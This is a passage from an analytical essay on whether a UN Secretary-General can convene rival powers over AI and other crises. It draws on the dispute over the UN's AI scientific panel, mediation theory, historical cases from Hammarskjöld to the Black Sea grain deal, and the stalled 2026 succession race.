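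Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate process. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most disputed passages during the negotiations, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Other delegations had accused Russia of quoting selectively from the summary by the dialogue's co-chairs and of giving too much attention to open-source technology. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), Chumakov said Western governments were using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology and helping poorer countries.

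Both accounts are plausible. A state can sincerely want cheaper access to AI and also enjoy isolating Washington. Praise for open-source software favors countries whose companies give their models away over countries whose companies sell access, even if it sounds purely technical. The Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025, but fifteen months later its members could not agree on a text supporting them.

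The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Since every member sits on the committee, the result will probably be similar.

Large powers sometimes want the same outcome. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that only the United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against an Assembly resolution on military AI. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but saw this one as a step towards centralised control. Other disputes affect resolutions on unrelated subjects. On the day of the AI vote, the United States said it could not support a text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

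The Secretary-General can invite two rival governments to private talks without an Assembly resolution, and can settle the agenda with them. Either government could insist on removing an item, which would be fairer to the rivals than a majority vote. But they could also leave out anything that embarrassed them both, including the harm their systems do to other countries.

### The dispute over the AI panel

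Rivals also need facts that neither side has produced. The UN's main attempt to provide them for AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members summarise existing research in yearly reports. The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

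The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk, she also said Washington would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the members had not been chosen transparently. Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Ukraine abstained because the Russian nominee had links to state institutions, including a senior role at a state-owned bank. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows that the list also included two American nominees, so nationality alone gives no clear sign of a tilt against Washington.

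Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden describe other weaknesses in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's preliminary report, published in July, names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund but gives no amounts or conditions, and it does not declare the members' interests. It warns that developers test their own systems, then relies heavily on their test results. The panel's secretariat sits in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote.

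Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want it to publish individual declarations, set up a committee on conflicts of interest, pool its donations and separate its scientific work from the secretariat. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. He says developing countries wanted governments to have some say in administering the panel and nominating experts, but richer countries opposed giving them any. Member states also did not want the digital office to run the secretariat, so its current location there is awkward. The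 founding resolution left the panel to write its own rules, and Oweke thinks the panel's choices before its first full report will decide whether governments trust it.

Neither the panel nor the UN seems to have replied publicly to the Umeå criticism. A week before it appeared, the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, had discussed the panel's independence at the UN briefing. Bengio said the panel makes no recommendations because they would politicise its work. Ressa said this was why the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She described its findings as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed, although according to the report, no member endorses every point.

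The panel's refusal to recommend policies makes it harder to accuse it of serving a government, but readers still don't know who paid, or how the members chose between conflicting evidence. The missing declarations would be easy to publish. The American objection is harder to meet, because the United States objects partly to the UN taking up the subject at all. But a government can still attend a meeting whose host it considers biased. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the panel presented its report, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

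### Would a neutral reporter be believed?

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, argued that neutrality can make a mediator useless. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), he modelled a dispute in which each side is unsure how determined the other is to fight. A mediator who knows that one side will fight can prevent a war by warning the other to give way. But a mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to give that warning even when it is false, so the side that hears it ignores it. Kydd concluded that a government will believe such a warning only from a mediator who is, in effect, on its side.

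In the power-grid incident, a reporter who wants only to stop country A from retaliating against B says "accident" whatever happened, so A learns no more from the report than it would from B's own denial. A still puts the probability of an attack at 0.4, and it retaliates. The reporter may know what happened and may be telling the truth this time, but A cannot tell whether the report is true.

Now suppose the reporter is a friend of A. It loses 20 from any retaliation, because it dislikes war, and it also feels a share *s* of A's losses. After an attack, a truthful report leads A to retaliate, and the reporter loses 20. A lie leads A to wait, so A loses 100 and the reporter loses 100*s*. The reporter therefore tells the truth about an attack when *s* is above 0.2. It has no reason to lie after an accident, so A can believe a reporter that feels more than a fifth of its losses. A reporter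 that dislikes war but feels none of A's losses can never convince A, however strong that dislike is.

But B may not want A's friend examining its computers. If B has a friend whom A tolerates, the two friends could examine the evidence together. States close to both rivals are also useful. In 1970 and 1971 Pakistan, a partner of both the United States and China, carried the secret messages that led to Henry Kissinger's first visit to Beijing.

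Kydd's argument assumes that the reporter cares only about the current crisis, but a standing forum also has a reputation to protect. With the accuracy assumed in the original example, an honest reporter persuades A to wait in 60% of incidents. A successful lie prevents one retaliation now, but if A discovers it and never believes the reporter again, the reporter prevents 0.6 fewer retaliations on average in each later incident. Lying is therefore a mistake if the reporter expects at least two later incidents, or at least four if A would discover only half of all lies. This reply is weakest in the most important case, a crisis that might end in nuclear war, because the reporter may not expect any later incidents.

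Other work has limited Kydd's conclusion further. Robert Rauchhaus, in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006), used a different model and found that impartial mediators can be credible and often do better than biased ones. Kydd, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), found more use for even-handed mediators when each side needs to learn whether the other can be trusted. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), questioned whether a mediator with no information of its own adds anything to direct talks, which implies that a mediator's access to evidence matters more than its sympathies.

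Some evidence from real negotiations favors biased mediators. In *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009), the political scientist Isak Svensson compared peace agreements in civil wars. Agreements reached with biased mediators more often included power-sharing and other lasting arrangements, perhaps because neutral mediators were in a hurry to end the fighting. But governments and rebels who accept a biased mediator may differ from those who refuse one, so the mediator's bias may not explain the result. Civil wars are also a poor guide to mediating an AI accident between great powers.

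Saadia Touval, an Israeli political scientist, thought weakness was a bigger problem for the UN than neutrality. In *Why the UN Fails*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1994 during the Bosnian war, he argued that the organisation is unsuited to mediating complex disputes and that reform would not change this. It can offer few rewards and make few threats of its own. Its promises are not credible, because the member states that must keep them may change their minds. It also cannot follow a flexible strategy, because every change needs a new agreement among governments with different aims. A single powerful state has none of these handicaps. The United States was closer to Israel than to Egypt in 1978, yet it brokered the Camp David accords, partly because it could offer aid to both and reassure Israel about the risks. Touval wanted the UN to encourage states to mediate and to support them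 when they did.

Defenders of the UN can point to El Salvador, where its envoy, Álvaro de Soto, mediated the agreement that ended a twelve-year civil war in January 1992. Touval attributed such successes to the end of the Cold War, which had made the great powers and the local parties ready to settle. The case fits both views, since de Soto did the negotiating and Washington pressed the Salvadoran government to accept the result.

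Touval's criticism is also less damaging to a forum than to a mediator. A host can ask two governments to compare accident reports without offering aid or threatening sanctions, and a Secretary-General acting through good offices can change plans without having the Council approve each change. The two governments still have to accept the invitation, and a neutral host makes that easier because neither loses face by coming, a benefit Kydd's model leaves out. Once there, each may trust evidence more if its own friends have checked it.

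## What a Secretary-General can bring about by convening

António Guterres told CNN in 2023 that the office of Secretary-General has "no power" and that "there's no money", according to a Global Observatory article on how his successor should begin. Yet governments have sometimes accepted proposals from a Secretary-General that they would have refused from each other.

### Four informal tools

The Global Observatory article lists four things that a new Secretary-General can do immediately: appoint people, show up in person, convene others and speak out. It claims that no recent Secretary-General has done all four well. These actions will not solve any major crisis by themselves, but a Secretary-General who neglects them will achieve nothing major. The article advises spending most of the first 100 days on appointments, and convening in the first year only on urgent questions of peace and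 security. On that timetable, talks on pandemics or AI would have to wait until the second year unless something went badly wrong first.

The Secretary-General's choice of envoys matters because they do most of the mediating, but governments restrict that choice. Jeffrey Feltman, an American who became head of the UN's political department in 2012, told Goldberg that he got the job because Washington insisted on an American (*Can the Next UN Secretary-General Restore the UN's Role as a Peacemaker?*).

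In March 2024 Guterres went to the Rafah crossing into Gaza, where he could brief the press but could not order anyone to let aid through. Convening can achieve more than a visit, because the people who accept the invitation may then act together. Global Observatory's *The UN’s Hidden Power Architecture* (2026), which deals mainly with development, suggests that a Secretary-General can build cross-regional coalitions that would not otherwise form.

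Speaking out can damage the other three. In October 2024 Israel barred Guterres from the country because he had condemned the widening war without naming Iran, which had just fired missiles at Israeli cities. He named Iran the next day, but Israel kept the ban. Kofi Annan wrote in 2006 that a Secretary-General should above all protect the weak against the strong, but could often do so only by keeping the confidence of the strong.

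Crises have ended after a Secretary-General used these tools, but it is hard to know whether they would have ended anyway.

### Hammarskjöld in Beijing, 1955

In January 1953, during the Korean War, an American B-29 bomber came down near the border between North Korea and China. China captured eleven of the crew and in November 1954 sentenced them as spies to between four and ten years in prison. The United States replied that they were uniformed members of the UN force in Korea. On 10 December the General Assembly condemned the trial by 47 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions, and asked Dag Hammarskjöld to seek the men's release by whatever means he thought best.

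The Assembly had made Hammarskjöld's job harder by condemning the government he had to persuade. That government, the communist one in Beijing, was not a UN member, since the rival government in Taiwan held China's seat. Hammarskjöld therefore cabled the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, to propose a visit, and argued that his right to take up the case came from the Charter and not from the Assembly's resolution. This argument, which diplomats later called the "Peking formula", allowed Zhou to receive him without accepting the condemnation. They talked in Beijing from 6 to 10 January 1955.

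Hammarskjöld came home without the airmen. China offered to let their families visit, but the United States would not allow them to travel. At the end of May China released four other American pilots, and on 1 August it announced that it had freed the eleven airmen. Zhou sent word that he had done so to maintain his friendship with Hammarskjöld, not because of the Assembly's resolution.

But Zhou's main reason for freeing the airmen was probably the prospect of direct talks with the United States. China had wanted such talks for months, and American and Chinese ambassadors opened them in Geneva on the day of the announcement. India had also been carrying messages between the two governments. Hammarskjöld gave Zhou a way to release the airmen without seeming to obey the Assembly or Washington, and kept their case under discussion during the seven months when the two governments had little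 direct contact. China held two CIA officers, caught on a separate mission, until 1971 and 1973.

### Thant and the Soviet ships, 1962

U Thant's role in the Cuban missile crisis is the most important case for the view that a Secretary-General can reduce the risk of nuclear war. On 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to the island. The blockade began two days later, while Soviet ships were on their way.

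That day Thant sent identical messages to Kennedy and Khrushchev. He asked the Soviet Union to suspend arms shipments to Cuba, and the United States to suspend the blockade, for two to three weeks while they talked. According to *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009), the idea came from smaller and neutral UN members, whom the representative of Cyprus had organised. Khrushchev accepted. Kennedy did not, because Soviet crews could have finished the missile sites during the pause, and many of his advisers derided the appeal.

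But Kennedy thought Thant could be useful and privately asked him for a second message. On 25 October Thant asked Khrushchev to keep his ships away from the interception area for a limited time, and asked Kennedy to have the navy avoid a direct confrontation. Kennedy accepted the same day and Khrushchev the next. *The Peacemaker*, a Publishers Weekly review of the 2025 biography by Thant's grandson, the historian Thant Myint-U, describes how Thant restated American and Soviet demands as UN initiatives so that neither side felt it was losing face.

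An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a leader's rival demands that he hold back his ships, and the Secretary-General requests the same thing. Holding them back is worth 10 to the leader because it avoids a clash. He would lose 15 in prestige by giving way to his rival, but only 4 by agreeing to the Secretary-General's request. He refuses his rival, since giving way would leave him 5 worse off, and accepts the Secretary-General's request, which leaves him 6 better off. But if he expects to win the clash, and so values avoiding it at only 3, he refuses the Secretary-General as well.

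How much Thant achieved depends partly on when the Soviet ships turned back. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Senate in 1963 that Thant's intervention "led to the diversion of the Soviet ships headed for Cuba". *Unsung Mediator* opens with this testimony. For *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), the journalist Michael Dobbs compared ships' positions with Soviet records. He found that by 23 October, the day before Thant's first message, Khrushchev had already ordered most of the ships carrying missiles and other weapons to turn back. Stevenson was therefore wrong about the most dangerous ships. Others, including tankers, were still sailing towards Cuba, and Thant's second message gave Khrushchev a public reason to hold them back.

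Many histories of the crisis barely mention Thant. They credit American resolve and the bargain of 27 and 28 October. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert secretly told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. *Unsung Mediator* gives Thant some credit for the bargain because he had pressed for the promise not to invade, in public and in private. Thant Myint-U goes further. According to Kirkus Reviews, his book *Peacemaker* calls Thant, his grandfather, a central figure in averting a nuclear catastrophe.

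Kennedy's conduct is better evidence of Thant's role than the family's view or the histories' omission of it. He asked for the second message when he could have written to Khrushchev himself, as he often did that week. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, said in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared another request in case the secret offer failed. Andrew Cordier, who had by then left the UN, would have given Thant a proposal to remove the missiles from both Cuba and Turkey, which Kennedy could then have accepted as a UN idea. Kennedy never needed the plan. Most plausibly, Thant lowered the risk of a clash at sea during two or three dangerous days, and the two leaders settled the main dispute themselves.

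Thant flew to Havana on 30 October to ask Fidel Castro to let UN observers check that the missiles had gone, but Castro refused. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American pilots could photograph them. In January 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union sent Thant a joint letter of thanks.

Thant had much less influence later in the decade. The Strategist's *Bookshelf*, another review of the biography, notes that the Vietnam War strained his relations with Washington almost to breaking point, and that critics blamed him for not doing more to prevent the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. His proposals in 1962 had given both leaders a way to stop when they wanted one, but neither side in Vietnam was ready to give up its aims.

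### The Black Sea grain deal

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, fighting at sea trapped about 20 million tonnes of grain in Ukraine, and world food prices rose to a record. Guterres met Vladimir Putin in Moscow on 26 April and Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv two days later, and proposed to both a plan for exporting the grain. After three months of negotiation, ministers signed the Black Sea Grain Initiative in Istanbul on 22 July.

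Ukraine refused to sign anything with Russia, so Türkiye and the UN signed one copy of the agreement with Ukraine and an identical copy with Russia. The UN also signed a memorandum with Russia, promising to help remove obstacles to Russian food and fertiliser exports. Western sanctions exempted those goods, but many banks, insurers and shipping firms would not handle them. Rebeca Grynspan, now a candidate to succeed Guterres, led the UN's work on this second agreement.

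Russia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the UN each sent staff to a Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul. Ships bound for Odesa or one of two nearby ports stopped near the Bosphorus, where a joint team checked that they carried no weapons. They then followed an agreed route through the mined waters, loaded, and stopped for a second inspection on the way out. The first ship left Odesa on 1 August. By the following July, more than 1,000 ships had carried nearly 33 million tonnes of grain and other food to 45 countries.

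The arrangement depended on Russia's consent from day to day as well as at each renewal. Russia suspended its participation for four days in the autumn of 2022, after an attack on its fleet at Sevastopol. The four teams had to inspect ships together, so any of them could cause delays without leaving the agreement. Monthly exports fell from 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022 to 1.3 million in May 2023. Russia complained that the UN had not delivered what the memorandum promised, above all the reconnection of Russia's agricultural bank to the SWIFT payments network.

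Modern Diplomacy's *The Case for a UN Secretary-General Who Champions Mediation* (2025) argues that the UN contributes most after a deal is reached, by damaging the reputations of parties that break their promises. Guterres had some chance to test this. On 11 July 2023 he wrote to Putin proposing a compromise on the bank, and he warned publicly that poor countries would suffer if the deal ended. Russia left on 17 July anyway and began bombing the ports.

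Ukraine then opened its own route along the western coast of the Black Sea and protected it by driving Russian warships away with missiles and sea drones. In December 2023 it exported more food that way than in the best month of the grain deal. Ukraine could not have opened this route in July 2022, when its navy had few such weapons, and its farmers could not wait because they needed storage space for the next harvest. So the deal allowed a year of exports that probably would not have happened otherwise.

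Guterres and his team wrote the first draft, signed the agreement so that Russia and Ukraine didn't have to sign with each other, and provided officials who could put an offer to Moscow. Türkiye's part was at least as important, because it controls the Bosphorus and was on speaking terms with both presidents. The case is encouraging for a forum that handles one well-defined problem during a war. But inspectors can easily count ships and grain and see whether a hold contains weapons, while a team comparing accounts of an AI accident would have much less to inspect.

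### Cyprus, Libya and the Strait of Hormuz

In the summer of 2017 Guterres joined talks in Crans-Montana, Switzerland, on reuniting Cyprus, which has been divided since Turkey invaded in 1974. The Greek and Turkish Cypriot leaders attended, with ministers from Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom. On 30 June Guterres proposed a six-point framework covering territory, property, power-sharing, the treatment of Greek and Turkish citizens, security guarantees and troops. The talks collapsed early on 7 July, mainly over how soon Turkish troops would leave and whether Turkey would keep a right to intervene.

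Guterres had an experienced envoy, went in person, and brought the right people into the same room with a proposal in front of them. His skill may have been at fault, but more likely the two sides still wanted incompatible things. He brought them together again in March 2025, when they agreed on smaller matters such as opening new crossing points and clearing mines.

In April 2019 Guterres went to Libya to support a national conference that the UN had planned for mid-month. On 4 April, while he was in Tripoli, the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar ordered his forces to attack the city. Guterres flew east to ask him to stop, but failed and left the country the same day. The conference never took place. Haftar had the support of several foreign governments and expected to win, so he stood to gain less from talks than from fighting.

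Eighteen months later the two sides signed a ceasefire in Geneva. By then Turkish drones and officers had helped defeat Haftar's attack. Stephanie Williams, an American, chaired the talks as acting UN envoy because Washington had blocked the Algerian diplomat Guterres wanted for the job. The UN had kept a negotiating channel ready, and the two sides used it after the fighting had changed what each could expect to gain.

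During the war on Iran in 2026, Guterres proposed a mechanism for shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. It would have been a natural successor to the grain deal, but conditions were less favourable. Under the grain deal, Russia received its own memorandum in return for letting Ukrainian ships pass. A government that can close a strait may prefer to keep that threat for the main peace negotiations, and the UN has little to offer it in exchange, as Touval warned. ETV Bharat's *What Will The Next Leader Of The UN Need* (2026) reported in October that the UN had been left out of the main efforts to end the wars in Iran, Ukraine and Gaza.

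A Secretary-General may be right to keep trying as often despite failures like these. If an attempt uses up time and reputation worth 2 units and a success is worth 50, trying makes sense whenever the chance of success is above 4%. Each attempt uses up more, though, if governments stop taking the invitations seriously.

### Evidence from many crises

Individual cases are a poor guide to how often UN diplomacy works, because people remember the dramatic ones. In *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (2012), the political scientists Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt used a standard catalogue of crises between states to study UN involvement between 1945 and 2002, which ranged from discussion to the use of troops. The seriousness of a crisis, which the Charter implies should determine where the UN gets involved, predicted the UN's response better than the interests of the Security Council's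 five permanent members did, although those interests also had some effect.

This is moderately good news about neutrality, but the study explains when the UN acts, not whether it succeeds. It also shows why success is difficult to measure. In an invented set of 200 crises, half are severe and half are mild. UN diplomacy raises the share that end peacefully from 40% to 50% among severe crises, and from 80% to 85% among mild ones. The UN takes part in 80 of the severe crises and 20 of the mild ones.

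- With the UN: 40 severe crises and 17 mild ones end peacefully, or 57 out of 100.
- Without the UN: 8 severe crises and 64 mild ones end peacefully, or 72 out of 100.

In this example, the UN helps in both kinds of crisis, but a simple comparison would suggest that it makes matters worse. If a Secretary-General took only promising cases, the same comparison would overstate his usefulness.

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006), by Beardsley and three colleagues, came closer to examining the effect of convening. It used historical crises and laboratory negotiations to compare mediators who only help the parties communicate, those who draft proposals, and those who use threats or rewards. Mediators who used threats or rewards did best at obtaining a formal agreement and ending the immediate crisis, while those who only helped the parties communicate did best at lowering tension for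 longer. Beardsley's *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) found that mediation tends to calm a crisis in the short run, but the peace may later break down, especially when the mediator relied on heavy pressure that did not last.

A Secretary-General mostly helps parties communicate and sometimes drafts proposals, so these results suggest modest but useful effects. The same selection problem applies, since parties that accept a mild mediator may already have been easier to reconcile. Nearly all the crises also concern territory, arms or regimes. Too few rivals have asked a mediator to help with an epidemic or a technical accident for anyone to measure the effect.

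### The Emergency Platform

Every Secretary-General described so far had to improvise, but Guterres tried to give the office a standing arrangement for convening in a crisis. His 2021 report on the UN's future, *Our Common Agenda*, proposed an Emergency Platform "to be convened in response to complex global crises". It would start automatically when a crisis was big enough and bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and independent experts.

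António Guterres proposed in a policy brief of March 2023 that the General Assembly authorise the Secretary-General in advance to activate the Emergency Platform when a shock affected many countries and several parts of the economy at once. His examples included pandemics, the release of a dangerous biological agent, a breakdown of the internet, an event in outer space and a major disruption of trade. The Secretary-General would first consult the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council and the countries most affected. Each activation would have a time limit, which the Secretary-General could extend.

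Critics, many of them American conservatives, called this a power grab. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that works on UN reform, rejected the charge. Judging by the text of the brief, the critics were wrong about the main point, because the platform would have had the power to convene but not to order a government to close a border, hand over medicine or pay for anything. But they had some grounds for concern, since one official could have decided, without a vote, that an event was a global emergency. Guterres also wanted participants to make commitments and answer for keeping them, which goes beyond the role of a forum. A government that distrusted the Secretary-General might reasonably have wanted a say before he convened the platform.

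Member states did not give him the standing permission. In September 2024 they adopted the Pact for the Future, a declaration on reforming international cooperation. In it they kept the idea of a complex global shock, accepted that the UN should help coordinate the response, and recognised the Secretary-General's role in convening governments. But they asked him only to consider ways of improving the response within his existing powers and in consultation with them. They added that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock, although its effects might be.

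As of early December 2026, governments do not seem to have revived the stronger version. When the war on Iran disrupted shipping, Guterres had to propose a separate mechanism for the Strait of Hormuz.

Losing the platform may matter less than it seems. In March 2022 Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without asking the Assembly. The group included UN agencies, development banks and several heads of government, and Grynspan coordinated its technical work. A Secretary-General can therefore do most of what the platform was meant to do by inviting the parties to meet. Advance permission might have saved a few days and made the invitations more awkward to refuse, but a great power could have stayed away under either arrangement.

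### The search for a successor

All of this depends heavily on the Secretary-General. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and by early December governments had not agreed on his successor. The formal search began on 25 November 2025, according to Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the Council.

The Council tests support for candidates through secret straw polls. Each of the 15 members receives a ballot for every candidate and marks it "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains that a candidate needs nine favourable votes and no veto from the permanent five. The polls are not binding. In the later rounds the permanent members have used red ballots and the others white ones, so everyone can see whether a candidate faces a possible veto but not who would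 cast it. The Council does not publish the figures, but they usually leak within hours.

The first poll took place on 30 July. The tenth, on 30 November, equalled the record set in 1996, whereas Guterres needed only six in 2016, as Infokava notes. These were the leading candidates in the tenth poll:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discourage, permanent members only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
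| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The figures come from Arab News, although Infokava gives Rodrigues-Birkett seven "discourage" votes instead of five. Grynspan has enough support to win if two permanent members change their minds. Nusseibeh needs only one permanent member to change its mind, but she is also one vote short of the nine required.

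According to Goldberg, every candidate promises to revive the UN's work as a peacemaker. That is easy to promise, so their records are more informative. In September 2022 Grossi crossed the front line in Ukraine to reach the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops had occupied, and left inspectors there. His agency later arranged local ceasefires so that crews could repair the plant's power lines. This is a good example of showing up and then convening over a narrow shared danger, but three permanent members still oppose him. Grynspan negotiated with Moscow over fertiliser. UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026) presumes that the two permanent members against her are Russia and the United States, which would mean that useful work with a great power does not secure its vote.

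Nusseibeh has pledged to make ending the war in Sudan a priority of her first 100 days. Critics accuse her country, the United Arab Emirates, of arming one side, the Rapid Support Forces. The Emirates denies this, but Sudan's government cut off relations with it in 2025 over the accusation. If Kydd's argument about biased mediators is right, Nusseibeh might have more influence over the Rapid Support Forces than a stranger would, but the other side would first have to accept her invitation.

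Ivonne Baki of Ecuador, who trails well behind, would limit the next Secretary-General to one five-year term. She says this would let the Secretary-General make hard decisions without worrying about re-election. Permanent members could no longer threaten to veto a second term for a host who offends them, though they would still have other threats. A Council diplomat told The National (2025) that the permanent members have to leave a Secretary-General room to mediate, or nobody will be able to.

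Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter contains no instructions for what to do if the Council has not chosen a new Secretary-General by the end of the year. UNA-UK had already made recommendations for interruptions to a Secretary-General's term in *The appointment of the UN Secretary-General and other executive heads* (2023). By mid-November 2026, officials were hurrying to write contingency plans, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, has mentioned "some type of caretaker or interim options", and some diplomats expect one of the current under-secretaries-general to fill in.

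A delay would leave the main obstacle in place, which is the veto held by each of the five permanent members. On 1 January five new elected members will replace five current ones on the Council, which may change who can reach nine votes.

The Assembly might try to appoint a Secretary-General without the Council. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Process for Selecting the Secretary General of the United Nations* (2025) concludes that the Charter forbids this, citing a 1950 International Court of Justice opinion on the admission of new member states, for which the Charter uses a similar procedure. Later in 1950 the Assembly nevertheless extended Trygve Lie's term by three years over a Soviet veto. Moscow no longer recognised him, so he could not carry messages between the Soviet Union and the United States. He announced his resignation in November 1952.

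The Secretariat would keep running during a vacancy, but invitations to heads of government go out in the Secretary-General's own name. A caretaker who might be gone in a month could hardly promise to keep a secret or follow up an agreement, so rivals in no hurry would probably wait for the permanent appointment.

In an emergency, governments might work with an acting Secretary-General rather than wait for a full appointment. U Thant was only acting Secretary-General during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and the Assembly gave him the full title on 30 November. He could write to Kennedy and Khrushchev because both governments had accepted his appointment the year before. A caretaker whom all five permanent members had approved could do the same.

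## Whether standing UN talks have reduced risk between rivals

Thant had to improvise during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, but the United States and the Soviet Union had begun regular disarmament talks in Geneva that March, in a committee that the General Assembly had endorsed. The two countries resumed the talks a month after the crisis. Supporters of a UN forum hope that regular meetings like these make crises rarer, or at least easier to end.

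Counting nuclear wars cannot test that hope. If the annual chance of nuclear war were 1% without regular talks and 0.5% with them, the chance of avoiding one for 60 years would be 55% without talks and 74% with them. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the talks worked should, after 60 years without nuclear war, think it just under 58% likely. Reaching 95% would take almost 600 years without one. The evidence therefore has to come from smaller events, such as a warning that arrived in time, an accident that a government admitted, or a weapon that a state decided not to build.

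Some researchers have counted lesser conflicts, which are more common. *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), by the political scientists Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom, compared pairs of states in different kinds of organisation. Pairs that shared membership of an organisation with a security mandate and well-developed institutions had fewer military disputes, but looser bodies seemed to make little difference. This is discouraging for a forum with no powers, although states that agree to join a strong organisation may already get on better than those that don't.

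### Eighteen nations in Geneva

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which met in Geneva in 1962, replaced a committee of ten states, five from each alliance, that had collapsed in June 1960 when the Soviet bloc walked out. Washington and Moscow agreed to add eight countries that belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. France refused to take its seat, so only seventeen delegations came. Communist China, which was not yet in the UN, had no seat and tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964.

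The American and Soviet delegates chaired the committee together. It met in the UN's Geneva offices with UN staff and interpreters and reported to the General Assembly, though it was not strictly a UN body. It could not bind anyone. These features make it the closest historical match to the forum the UN's supporters now propose, except that the Secretary-General did not convene it.

The committee's most direct contribution to safety was the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send, translate and decode. In December 1962 the American delegation gave the committee a paper on preventing war by accident or miscalculation, which proposed a direct link between the two capitals, among other measures. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline proposal the following April, and the two countries' delegates to the committee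 signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

The hotline had its first serious test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. This is good evidence that the hotline removed a possible cause of misunderstanding, though nobody can say how likely a clash would have been without it.

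The two governments could have signed the hotline agreement anywhere, since it involved nobody else. The committee helped by already having their delegates, with experts and instructions, in the same city when the Cuban crisis gave their leaders a reason to act.

The committee did worse on nuclear tests. It spent more than a year on a ban, and the main dispute was over how many inspections a year each side would allow on its territory. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered two or three. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow without the other delegations. In less than two weeks they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspections. They used a draft that the United States and Britain had presented to the committee the year before, so the earlier discussion was of some use, but the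 three powers had to negotiate outside the committee to reach agreement.

### The committee's part in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations divided in a similar way. Each superpower produced a draft in 1965. They disagreed mainly about an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, which Moscow feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. American and Soviet officials settled this in private during 1966, partly while their foreign ministers were in New York for the General Assembly. In August 1967 they gave the committee identical drafts with the article on inspection left blank, which they completed in January 1968.

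The other delegations had more influence on what states without nuclear weapons would get in return. In 1965 the eight non-aligned members had persuaded the Assembly to ask for a balance of obligations between states with nuclear weapons and those without. They and others then obtained firmer promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and an article committing every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The two superpowers could have written a treaty alone, but they needed a hundred other governments to forgo nuclear weapons, and they could ask all of them at the UN.

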